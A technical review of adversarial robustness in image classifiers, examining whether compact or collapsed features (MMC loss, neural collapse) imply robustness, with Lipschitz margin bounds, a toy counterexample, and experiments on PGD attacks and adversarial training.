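The positions of the centres come from *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018), which considers classes that form Gaussian clouds of equal spread. When the clouds are far apart, the average distance from a point to the boundary between two clouds is about half the distance between their means. The paper proves that, for means of limited length that add up to zero, only a simplex maximizes the smallest of these half-distances. With ten centres of length 10, that smallest half-distance is 7.45.

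The construction places the first centre on the first axis. It then chooses the coordinates of each later centre one by one, so that the centre's cosine with every earlier centre is −1/(C − 1), and scales all the centres to the preset length. Neural collapse leads to the same arrangement, so on a balanced training set the MMC loss and cross-entropy with weight decay have the same ideal geometry, up to scale and a shift of the origin.

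Pang and colleagues warn that fixed centres may be too rigid for harder tasks such as ImageNet. They suggest letting each centre move a little or placing the centres of related classes close together, but do not test either idea.

Theorem 2 gives the density under the MMC loss. The contours are spheres around c_y with radius √(2ℓ), and the density near z is, in the printed version, proportional to

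N_y p_y(ℓ) / ℓ^((d−1)/2)

The exponent is wrong for the same reason as in Theorem 1. A ball of radius √(2ℓ) has a volume proportional to ℓ^(d/2). The volume of a thin shell is the derivative of this with respect to ℓ, times Δℓ, so for a fixed Δℓ it is proportional to ℓ^((d−2)/2). In two dimensions, the disc inside a contour has area 2πℓ, so all rings with the same Δℓ have the same area. The printed formula incorrectly gives smaller areas for rings closer to the centre.

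A Gaussian cloud of examples around c_y gives another check on the exponent. If each coordinate has variance v, the share of examples per unit of loss is proportional to ℓ^((d−2)/2) e^(−ℓ/v). Dividing by the correct shell volume leaves e^(−ℓ/v), which is the Gaussian density. Using the printed exponent instead leaves an extra factor of 1/√ℓ, which makes the density infinite at c_y.

With 64 dimensions, the correction only lowers the exponent from 31.5 to 31, and the main conclusion still holds. If training halves every feature's distance from its centre, the density rises by a factor of 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions.

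Pang and colleagues see a further advantage in the numerators. With N training examples in C classes, N_y averages N/C, while N_yj averages N/C². ImageNet has about 1,300 examples per class but, on average, fewer than two for each combination of a class and its strongest rival. However, dividing a class into groups by rival doesn't move any of its features apart. If features from several groups lie in the same small region, the original definition of ΔN counts them all, so the groups' densities add up.

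### Ordinary softmax falls outside the theorem

Theorem 1 requires q_y and q_j to differ, but in ordinary softmax they are always equal, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge in a remark after the theorem. For equal values, they claim only that the loss puts features between two hyperplanes and does not explicitly supervise their density. This is much weaker than claiming that the loss drives features apart.

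The definition of density also gives no useful answer here. The region between two parallel hyperplanes has infinite volume, so the density is zero for any finite training set, even if all the features of a class lie at a single point, where density in any ordinary sense is infinite. The problem is the assumption that features spread evenly along a contour. Under neural collapse, all the features of a class lie at one point on the contour, which is as far from an even spread as possible.

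The theorem doesn't describe the full L-GM loss either, although that loss lets variances differ between classes. Wan and colleagues noticed that a feature can be far from its class mean and still be classified correctly, as long as the other means are farther away. To keep features near their class means, they added a second term that penalizes features for being unlikely under their own class's Gaussian. When all variances equal one, this term is the center loss plus a constant. Pang and colleagues analyse a version of the loss without this second term.

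As evidence that features spread too thinly, Pang and colleagues cite Wan and colleagues' plots of two-dimensional MNIST features. In those plots, features trained with L-GM roughly follow the intended Gaussian clouds, unlike those trained with softmax. But two dimensions are too few for a simplex of ten classes, so the plots can't show how compact softmax features become with enough dimensions.

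### How dense the training features become

Cross-entropy alone leaves the positions of features open, but engineers rarely minimise it alone. In the unconstrained features model with weight decay, all training features of a class coincide at the optimum, so the density at that point is infinite. The whole objective therefore does not leave the positions open in this model.

In defence of Pang and colleagues, real training often stops well short of that optimum, as it did in the MNIST network that Rupa trained with cross-entropy alone. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that scatter on the training data became very small in many networks, but VGG networks kept noticeable scatter on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 even after the training loss had fallen below 0.00001.

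The two losses also differ in how they act on a feature vector. With ten centres of length 10, a feature vector 3 units from its own centre, towards another, is still about 4.5 units from the decision boundary. If the output weights equal the centres, its logit margin is 66 and softmax gives the wrong class a probability of about 10^−29. The cross-entropy gradient is then practically zero, so the feature stays where it is, whereas the MMC gradient, z − c_y, still has length 3. This supports a modest version of the claim, that cross-entropy stops compacting a class once its examples are confidently correct and the MMC loss continues.

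Comparing densities between losses is harder than the theorems suggest, because density depends on scale. Halving every feature vector and doubling every output weight changes neither the logits nor the robustness, but in 64 dimensions it multiplies the density by 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, so density alone can't determine robustness. Fixing the class centres partly addresses this problem, because it sets the distance between classes, and density then measures how compact the features are relative to that distance.

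A measure that ignores scale would allow a fairer comparison. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, divide all features by the length of the longest one and then compute V, the expected squared distance of a class's features from their mean. They prove that, for a network without output biases, the probability of confusing this class with another is at most 1/(1 + m²/V), where m is the distance from the class mean to the boundary between the two classes, measured on the same scale. If V is 1% of m², the bound is about 1%.

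This bound makes precise the idea that compact classes help, and it holds for new images as well as training images if V is computed over the whole distribution. But it bounds the error only on clean images. An attacker's images don't come from that distribution, and the bound doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the features.

### Whether density can replace examples

No theorem supports the step from dense features to robust learning. Pang and colleagues introduce it with the word "intuitively" and cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues, but that result concerns the number of independent examples in input space.

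Schmidt and colleagues consider two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1. Each input has D values and equals yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is an unknown vector with norm √D, so a typical entry of θ has size 1. The noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a small constant times D^(1/4), so for large D the noise in any single entry can far exceed the signal.

One training example is still enough to classify clean inputs with at most 1% error if we use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the signal adds about D to the score because all D entries contribute in the same direction, while most of the noise cancels.

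An attacker who can change each entry by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so this sum is roughly Dσ, and the attack succeeds once ε exceeds about 1/σ. Averaging yx over n examples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n. Withstanding a fixed ε therefore takes at least about ε²σ² examples. At the highest noise level, this number is proportional to ε²√D, so it grows with the square root of the input dimension, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

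Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learning method can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√D/log D, the expected robust error of any method is at least (1 − 1/D)/2, which is close to guessing. In the proof, θ is random, and the attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the n examples, then subtracts it from inputs of the first class and adds it to inputs of the second. Conditional on the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.

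"Any method" includes training a network with the MMC loss. In the setting where the need for more examples has been proved, packing the features together cannot reduce that need. The training set contains the same n inputs however close together h places their features, so packing adds no information about θ.

It is also unclear what the network would learn from the extra local examples. With preset centres, the rule that turns features into classes is fixed before training, so the network learns only h, and it learns h from images.

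The best reply is a second model in the same paper, where every input value is either 1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class only slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust. But if the network first replaces every non-negative value with 1 and every negative value with −1, this thresholding undoes any attack with ε below 1, and a single training example is enough for at most 1% robust error. A suitable feature map can therefore replace a large number of examples.

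The thresholding layer also worked on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, greatly reducing the number of images needed for robust training. Schmidt and colleagues saw no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values vary continuously.

This reply supports the idea that features matter, but not the idea that their density does. In the second model, thresholding doesn't change the clean inputs, because all their values are already 1 or −1, so the density of the training examples stays the same. Robustness comes from mapping each perturbed input back to the clean one, which the density of clean features does not measure. Some later work treats the two properties separately. *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection* (2024) combines a loss for compact classes with a second component that keeps the features of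 noisy images close to those of clean ones.

### Density around test images

Against an attacker, it is the density around test features that matters. Hui and colleagues measured the scatter of training and test features separately, in ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets. Training scatter usually became small, but test scatter remained much larger in every case. On CIFAR-10, the test features did not collapse even by a more lenient measure, which allows a feature to be near any of ten cluster centres, including a wrong one.

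Hui and colleagues then varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the test features became more compact, but the training features became less compact. The MMC loss is meant to substitute for extra data by making training features denser, so adding real data had the opposite effect. They caution that they stopped training at a fixed low loss, and they expect that with unlimited training time the training scatter would vanish for every dataset size.

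Because of this gap, dense training features under cross-entropy don't imply dense test features, which partly defends the density argument against the objection from neural collapse. The MMC loss has the same problem, because it too acts only on training images. Pang and colleagues' plot of features from a network trained with the MMC loss shows all 10,000 MNIST test images forming ten clusters, but MNIST is an easy dataset, and Theorem 2 describes only training features. Sakamoto and Sato bound the difference between the features' scatter on the training set and over the whole distribution. Their bound depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices, so training compactness carries over to new images only under conditions on h.

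The most direct evidence that nearby training features help robustness comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. For each test image, they computed the average distance in feature space to its nearest training images, after finding that density estimation worked poorly with hundreds or thousands of feature dimensions. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, robustness declined steadily as this distance grew. The pattern was similar whether they measured distance with features from an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

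This correlation could arise because unusual images are harder to classify, so Zhang and colleagues also moved test images away from the training data by slightly changing the contrast of MNIST digits or adding a grey background. The network's accuracy on the altered digits hardly fell, but small perturbations could now fool it.

These results fit the view that robustness learned at a training image extends to other images with similar features. The networks had learned to resist attacks at their training images, through adversarial training or a method with provable guarantees. Schmidt and colleagues found the same gap between training and test images on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on all its training images but on only 47% of test images. For such a network, bringing test features closer to training features could plausibly help. But training with the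 MMC loss on clean images does not teach the network to resist attacks even at the training images.

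## Why separated features do not guarantee separated inputs

Sample density, feature margins and the angles of a simplex all describe where h places clean images. An attacker changes the image, so the outcome also depends on how far the feature vector moves in response. The Lipschitz constant of h limits this movement. It is a number L such that, for any two images x and x′,

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

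where both distances are Euclidean. If L is 100, changing an image by a distance of 0.01 moves its feature vector by at most 1.

### From feature margin to input margin

Let x be an image with feature margin d, and let x′ be any image that the network assigns to another class. Then h(x) and h(x′) lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so they are at least d apart. Moving the features by d requires changing the image by at least d/L, which gives

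input margin ≥ feature margin / L

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, write this bound in terms of logits. For a correctly classified image, a perturbation δ leaves the prediction unchanged if every wrong class j satisfies

s_y − s_j ≥ L ‖w_y − w_j‖ ‖δ‖

Dividing both sides by ‖w_y − w_j‖ turns the left side into the distance from the feature vector to the boundary with class j, so the two bounds are the same. A simpler version uses L_F, the Lipschitz constant of the whole map from image to logits:

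input margin ≥ logit margin / (√2 L_F)

The √2 comes from comparing two logits. If the logit vector moves a Euclidean distance t, the gap between two logits shrinks by at most √2 t, which happens when the larger falls by t/√2 and the smaller rises by t/√2. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) gives the factor for other norms. It is 2 when changes in both the image and the logits are measured by their largest absolute entry.

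*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that these bounds guarantee that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network misclassifies an image with high confidence, it gives the same wrong prediction for every perturbation within the bound.

L is also a worst case over all images, and h may be much less steep near x than elsewhere. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, proves a local version. Suppose that within a distance r of x, each difference s_y − s_j changes by at most L_x per unit of change in the image. Then no perturbation shorter than both r and the logit margin divided by L_x can change the prediction. Khazem's training method aims to increase the margin and reduce L_x by rewarding larger logit margins and similar predictions on noisy or blurred copies of an image. But Khazem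 acknowledges that small changes under random noise don't imply a small L_x, and the experiments test ordinary image corruptions instead of attacks.

### What the bound gives for a simplex

In a simplex of ten classes with class points at length 1, any two class points are 1.49 apart, and the decision boundary between them is 0.745 from each. If the feature map's Lipschitz constant L is 100, the guaranteed input margin is 0.745/100, or about 0.0075. This covers a change of one step (1/255, or about 0.0039) in a single colour value, but not two.

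The usual limit for CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 colour values by up to 8/255. Such a perturbation has a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about 233 times the guaranteed margin. The simplex would guarantee robustness at this limit only if L were at most 0.43.

A large L does not prove that an attack exists. The true input margin can be much larger than the bound, because h may be steepest far from the image in question, or its steepest change may move the features in a direction that does not change the predicted class.

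However, the placement of the classes sets a minimum for L. If two training images from different classes are 0.1 apart and their features are 1.49 apart, L is at least 14.9. Moving the classes further apart in feature space raises this minimum, because the images stay where they are.

Doubling every feature vector increases the distance between class points to 2.98 and the feature margin to 1.49, but it also doubles L to 200, so the guaranteed input margin is still 0.0075. If the biases are zero, the network predicts the same class as before for every possible image, so no input margin changes. The preset length of 10 for the centres in the MMC loss therefore gives no protection by itself.

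The same is true of logits. *LiST* (2026), which trains networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, notes that dividing the logits by a temperature τ scales their Lipschitz constant by 1/τ. Late in training, cross-entropy keeps increasing the logit margins, but any growth that comes only from lengthening the logit vectors increases the Lipschitz constant L_F by the same factor.

### Identical clean features with different robustness

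*CÆNL* shows that clean geometry does not limit the steepness of h, even indirectly, using a family of small ReLU networks that agree on every clean example but differ in robustness.

The dataset has four examples, each a point (u, v) in the unit square. Class 1 consists of (0.25, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.6), and class 2 of (0.75, 0.4) and (0.75, 0.6). The main component of the feature map is a narrow triangular spike. For a starting point t and a number η between 0 and 1/8, let

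T_t(u) = ([u − t]₊ − 2[u − t − η]₊ + [u − t − 2η]₊) / η

where [·]₊ is the ReLU function. The spike is zero up to t, rises to 1 at t + η and returns to zero at t + 2η. With b = 0.2 and c = √0.96 ≈ 0.98, the feature vector is

z = (a(u), b(10v − 5))

a(u) = c(2 − 4u) − 2c T_0.25(u) + 2c T_0.75(u)

The output weights are w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (−1, 0), without biases, so the network predicts class 1 wherever a(u) is positive.

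Both spikes are zero at u = 0.25 and u = 0.75, so they do not affect the clean examples. For every η, the features of class 1 are (c, −b) and (c, b), and those of class 2 are (−c, −b) and (−c, b). All four features have length 1. The within-class scatter is b² = 0.04 and the between-class scatter is c² = 0.96. Each example has a feature margin of 0.98, a logit margin of 1.96 and a loss of 0.132, and the network classifies all four correctly.

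Now the attacker adds η to u. For class 1, this reaches the peak of the first spike, and a(u) becomes −c(1 + 4η), which is negative. For class 2, it reaches the peak of the second spike, and a(u) becomes c(1 − 4η), which is positive. All four predictions change, and η can be as small as we like.

Removing both spikes leaves the clean features, logits and loss as they were, but the boundary is then at u = 0.5, a distance of 0.25 from every example. The Lipschitz constant of the feature map is its steepest slope, which is 4c without the spikes and 4c + 2c/η with them:

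| Spikes | Feature margin | Lipschitz constant | Smallest input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.98 | 3.92 | 0.25 |
| η = 0.1 | 0.98 | 23.5 | 0.042 |
| η = 0.01 | 0.98 | 200 | 0.0049 |
| η = 0.001 | 0.98 | 1,964 | 0.0005 |

In every row, the smallest input margin equals the feature margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, so the bound is exact here.

The construction also works with b = 0 and c = 1. The two examples of each class then share one feature vector, the feature vectors of the two classes point in opposite directions, and each equals the output weight of its class. This is complete neural collapse for two classes, yet the input margin can still be arbitrarily small. Measurements of clean features, logits or loss therefore cannot guarantee robustness without some limit on h.

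*CÆNL* cautions that the construction doesn't show what happens in trained networks. The spikes need ever larger weights as η shrinks, so weight decay would favour the network without them. In images, though, a steep spike isn't necessary, because small effects from thousands of colour values can add up to a large change, as Goodfellow and colleagues calculated.

A steep h may also explain why the pairwise logistic loss of Nar and colleagues did not produce a large input margin in neural networks. They suggest this, but it is untested because they report neither the feature margins nor the Lipschitz constants of these networks.

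They attribute the better results of their squared loss partly to gradient descent on squared error tending to settle on solutions with a small Lipschitz constant. Once a network meets this loss's fixed target, scaling up the features or weights only raises the loss, so a smaller Lipschitz constant for the score means a larger guaranteed input margin.

### Guarantees from a known Lipschitz constant

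To turn the bound into a usable guarantee, we need an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. The method that takes the least computation is to multiply the constants of the individual layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and for ReLU it is 1. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rare.

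Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the resulting error in a small convolutional network with ordinary training. The median guaranteed radius was 0.012, but the DeepFool attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97, about 80 times as large. Most of the difference came from multiplying the layers' constants, which gave an overall constant about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Using a global constant instead of a local one contributed a factor of only 1.13, and the remaining factor of 1.82 was the gap between the local estimate and the attack.

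Better estimates are hard to obtain. According to Luo, methods that compute exact local Lipschitz constants for ReLU networks work only on small networks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks vacuous.

Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore changed the training to add √2 R L_F to every wrong logit before computing the loss, where R is the desired input margin. The logit margin that an example needs then grows with L_F, so the network can't meet the requirement just by scaling up its logits. The preset margin in CosFace doesn't depend on the steepness of h. In the small network, the new method raised the median guaranteed radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is more than the median perturbation that DeepFool needed to fool the ordinary network.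 When R is very large, however, the best solution is a constant function that ignores the image.

They also trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and ran 100 steps of the Carlini and Wagner attack without restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Perturbation 0.2 | Perturbation 0.5 | Perturbation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
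| Penalty on each layer's largest singular value | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Margin scaled by L_F | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The penalty on singular values hardly helped. Tsuzuku and colleagues explain that batch normalisation cancels the penalty by rescaling the features after each layer, and that the penalty does nothing to enlarge the margins. Their own method did better against the attack, but its guarantee was still weak in this larger network, where the guaranteed radius exceeded 0.029 for only about half of the test images.

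Many newer networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction. They often use orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, so multiplying the layers' constants no longer overestimates the network's constant by much. Brau and colleagues explain that in a two-class network of this kind, the guarantee equals the true input margin if the difference between the two logits is the distance from the image to the boundary. Some networks are designed to have this property.

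*LiST* observes that fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 often prevents a network from producing the large margins that a guarantee needs, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note that strict limits reduce clean accuracy. For years these networks were also small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, this improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a perturbation length of 1. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly with a guarantee at that length. All of these guarantees require a logit margin that is large relative to the Lipschitz constant, but none requires compact classes.

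### When feature margins track input margins

In many adversarially trained networks, an image's logit margin is a good guide to its input margin. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if ranking images by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. They measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of image pairs that the two margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 means that the two margins put 87.5% of pairs in the same order.

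They tested 32 adversarially trained networks, including ResNets and transformers, most of them from RobustBench. They estimated input margins on all 10,000 test images using FAB, an attack that searches for the closest image with a different prediction. They measured distance by the largest change to any colour value. To check the estimates, they compared the share of correctly classified images with an estimated margin above 8/255 to the accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

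| Networks | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all but two | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, trained by the method of Xu and others | 1 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, trained by the method of Ding and others | 1 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |

With correlations this high, the logit margin can identify vulnerable images without running an attack. Ngnawé and colleagues set a threshold for each network that flagged 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255. In the 30 networks with high correlations, the threshold also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust images. In the two exceptions, it flagged about 83% of them.

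Both exceptions come from training methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. Low robustness doesn't explain them, because the network with a correlation of 0.43 has a robust accuracy of 63.9%, while a CIFAR-100 network with a robust accuracy of 19.0% has a correlation of 0.83. Unequal distances between the output weights are not the main reason either, because replacing the logit margin with the exact feature margin raised the two low correlations only to 0.45 and 0.32.

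The features of these two networks still contain information about the input margin, although the features' distance to the decision boundary summarizes it poorly. Ngnawé and colleagues used 5,000 images to train a small additional network to predict the input margin from the feature vector. Its predictions had correlations of 0.62 and 0.57 with the actual input margin.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant would not ensure margin consistency. Suppose L is 10. One image has a feature margin of 1, and h stretches distances tenfold around it, so its input margin is 0.1. Another has a feature margin of 0.5, and h preserves distances around it, so its input margin is 0.5. Both cases satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but the first image has the larger feature margin and the smaller input margin.

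Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that h stretches distances by about the same factor around every image, at least in the directions that lead to the decision boundary. The input margin would then be proportional to the feature margin. In support of this, they found that images with larger input margins had feature vectors further from those of their closest adversarial examples. This distance between feature vectors also increased with the logit margin.

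Adversarial training probably encourages this even stretching. It penalises h when a permitted perturbation of a training image moves its features across the boundary, which discourages abrupt changes like the spikes in the *CÆNL* construction. Ordinary training evaluates h only at the clean images, so it applies no such penalty. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test ordinary networks. They considered input margins less meaningful when robust accuracy is zero, since every image is then close to the boundary.

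These correlations compare images within one network, but the stretching factor can differ between networks. A loss that widens a network's feature margins could therefore leave its input margins unchanged, even if the logit margin perfectly ranks that network's images by input margin.

Neural collapse could also weaken the relationship between logit margins and input margins. If all images of a class had the same feature vector, they would all have the same logit margin, so it could not be used to tell vulnerable images from robust ones. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that real networks don't collapse completely, and that the information about an image's input margin is in how far its feature vector deviates from the class mean. Losses that pack each class more tightly reduce this deviation.

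## What adversarial perturbations do to the features of trained networks

The spikes in the *CÆNL* construction prove that a network can have fully collapsed features and almost no input margin. Training, however, might favour smoother feature maps in real networks. Papyan and colleagues thought it did, because their networks became harder to fool as neural collapse proceeded. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked collapsed networks and found that perturbations of the usual size moved the features from one corner of the simplex to another.

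### The claim that robustness grows with collapse

Papyan and colleagues ran DeepFool on 100 test images for each of their 21 networks. This attack treats the decision boundaries around an image as flat, steps to the nearest one and repeats until the predicted class changes. They divided the Euclidean length of each perturbation by that of the image and averaged over the images. Most of the increase in this average came after the training error reached zero. From that epoch to the last, the average rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across the 21 networks.

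The median gain is modest. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with a relative length of 0.0252 typically changes each colour value by about 3.4 steps out of 255 if image length is measured on the original pixel values, or about 1.6 steps if it is measured on the normalised values that the network receives. The usual attack limit is eight steps. The mean is ten times the median, so the ten networks above the median must have gained at least 0.49 on average, or about half the length of an image, which is an easily visible change. DeepFool may have missed much closer adversarial examples for some of these images.

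DeepFool also returns just one perturbation that changes the prediction, so its length is only an upper bound on the input margin, and this bound can rise because the attack has become less effective. The test images apparently included some that the network had already misclassified, and for those a longer perturbation only means that the wrong prediction is harder to change. The average length also doesn't determine robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit. On RobustBench, the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has zero robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255.

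The gains, if real, may not come from collapse. The learning rate fell twice during each run, and many other properties of a network change over hundreds of epochs. Collapse was also far from complete on the harder datasets. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet.

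Papyan and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect the gains. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches different directions. A simplex matrix has equal nonzero singular values, so it doesn't amplify noise in one direction much more than in another. The researchers compare this with earlier methods that improved robustness by keeping the weight matrices close to orthogonal. But those methods constrain layers throughout the network, while the simplex constrains only the last one. Equal singular values in the last layer limit how the logits respond to the features, but the attacker exploits how the features respond to the image.

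Some theory suggests that fitting the training data exactly reduces robustness. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) recounts a proof that the smallest-norm linear model that fits every training point has a higher error under attack than regularised models. That result concerns regression, so it applies to classifiers only by analogy.

### From one corner of the simplex to another

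Su and colleagues trained VGG11 and a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained for 400 epochs, long enough for collapse on the training images, and ran each experiment three times. At each epoch they measured, they perturbed the training images by attacking the current network with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 (five steps on ImageNette). As a control, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the same images.

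Training images give collapse its best chance to help, because the features of test images are more scattered.

The noise hardly changed any measure of collapse. The attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and Su and colleagues found that the perturbed features, grouped by true class, formed neither compact classes nor a simplex. The damage increased steadily as the limit rose from 2/255 to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the noise is typically as long as the longest perturbation the 8/255 limit allows. Two changes of similar length therefore had very different effects on the features, as expected if h is steep in a few directions and much flatter in most others.

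Su and colleagues then grouped the perturbed features by the class that the network predicted. The mean of each new group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class. They give the scale of these deviations as 0.2 radians, or 11°, compared with 96.4° between classes. The lengths of the new means and the sizes of the groups varied widely. Su and colleagues call the movement of features from one class to another "cluster leaping."

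They consider the result surprising because the attack only tries to raise the loss for the true class and could have left the features far from every class. The gradient of the loss makes it less surprising, since an attack that raises the loss pushes z along the sum of p_l(w_l − w_y) over the wrong classes l. Once one wrong class j has most of the probability, this direction is close to w_j − w_y, which points from the corner of the true class to the corner of class j.

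The small angles are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they describe averages, and an average can point along a class mean even if no single feature vector is close to that direction. Suppose that an attack on ten collapsed classes moves every feature vector only halfway, to the decision boundary, where it is 48° from both the mean of its original class and the mean of the class it moves toward. If the features moved toward class j come equally from the nine other classes, their components perpendicular to the mean of class j cancel, and their average points exactly along that mean.

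A second experiment by Su and colleagues avoids this problem with a targeted attack, in which PGD lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. They assigned the targets in a circle, so that images of class 1 were pushed toward class 2, images of class 2 toward class 3, and so on. Each group then had the same number of images, all from one original class, so the deviations couldn't cancel. The attack succeeded on every image. The cosines between the new means approached −1/9, the value for a simplex, and each mean lined up with the clean mean of its target class. If the features had stopped halfway to the target class, the means of neighbouring groups would have had a cosine of 0.375.

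The features had therefore moved, on average, most of the way to the other corner, about twice the feature margin. The new means had unequal lengths and the features scattered around them, so they didn't exactly reproduce the clean simplex. The distance partly reflects the attack method, because PGD keeps increasing the network's confidence in the wrong class after crossing the boundary. DeepFool, which stops at the boundary, would leave the features about halfway. Still, the experiment shows that a perturbation of 8/255 is enough to cross the whole gap between two collapsed classes.

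*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for such movements, using toy models that fit seven directions into two dimensions. The directions overlap, so small changes to several inputs can add up to a shift towards the wrong class. The last layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has more than enough dimensions for ten class directions, so such overlap would have to arise in earlier layers.

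### Adversarially trained networks

Su and colleagues also trained the same networks on PGD examples until the networks classified all clean and perturbed training images correctly. Neural collapse occurred here too. The clean and perturbed features each formed a simplex, and the angle between corresponding class means shrank towards zero, so the two simplices were effectively the same. The perturbed features remained more scattered than the clean ones. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean gave a classifier that also resisted the perturbations.

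The angle between the mean clean and perturbed features first grew and then shrank during training. Su and colleagues explain that at the start the network hardly separates the classes, so an attack has no clusters to move features between. As clean accuracy improves, clusters form and attacks begin to move features between them. Later the network learns to keep the perturbed features in place.

Adversarial training should produce both simplices. It minimises cross-entropy on perturbed images, and in the unconstrained features model, minimising cross-entropy with weight decay leads to a simplex whatever the images are. The perturbation δ can be zero, so the loss on a clean image can't exceed the worst loss within the limit. Once the worst loss is close to zero, the clean features must also be deep inside their own regions. The simplex of perturbed features therefore probably results from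 the network learning to resist the attack, rather than causing that resistance.

This geometry doesn't extend to test images, where the perturbed features of the adversarially trained networks formed no simplex and robust accuracy was below 40%. Both clean and perturbed test features were even further from collapse than in ordinary networks. Robust test accuracy also fell during much of the training, a problem known as robust overfitting. It rose somewhat near the end, even as the angles between the class means of the test features moved further from those of a simplex.

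### TRADES, a robust method without collapse

TRADES is a widely used alternative to adversarial training. It keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack:

L_TRADES = L(x, y) + β × KL(p(x), p(x′))

p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image, and x′ is the image perturbed using PGD to make the second term large. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are equal. Su and colleagues set β to 6.

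Both terms approached zero during training, as in the adversarially trained networks. But the scatter within classes remained about ten times as large as after adversarial training, for both clean and perturbed images, and the class means did not approach a simplex. Su and colleagues found the same on all three datasets, possibly because the second term rewards unchanged predictions regardless of where the feature vector lies within its class's region.

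These experiments show that collapse is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Ordinary networks with collapsed features misclassified every perturbed training image, while TRADES produced robust networks without collapse. The evidence that collapse is not sufficient is stronger, because a single successful attack proves a network vulnerable. The evidence that it is not necessary comes from one training method, and the difference is one of degree, because TRADES networks still have to keep the features of perturbed images inside the right regions. Robustness therefore does not require tight clusters at the corners of a simplex, but it may still require some separation.

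There is also no reason to attribute the vulnerability to collapse. Ordinary training often stops well before collapse, as Hill and colleagues found for ResNet-50 and BERT, and the resulting networks are still vulnerable.

### Layer by layer

The simplex describes only the features just before the final linear layer. To study earlier layers, Su and colleagues measured the scatter within classes after each block of their trained networks. On clean images, this scatter shrank gradually from block to block, and it shrank more slowly in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones.

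In the early layers of an ordinary network, adversarial images clustered by class as tightly as clean images did, and they scattered only in later layers. Su and colleagues classified each perturbed image by the nearest class mean at a given layer. In early layers, this method was right about 40% of the time on both training and test images, although the network itself misclassified all of them. The method did worse in adversarially trained networks, but the two results aren't comparable because each network faced perturbations made against itself, and perturbations that fool a robust network are harder to resist.

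A more serious caveat is that PGD was optimized against the output of the full network. Its objective did not reward disturbing the early features more than was needed to change the final prediction. Testing whether the early layers are robust requires an attack that targets them directly.

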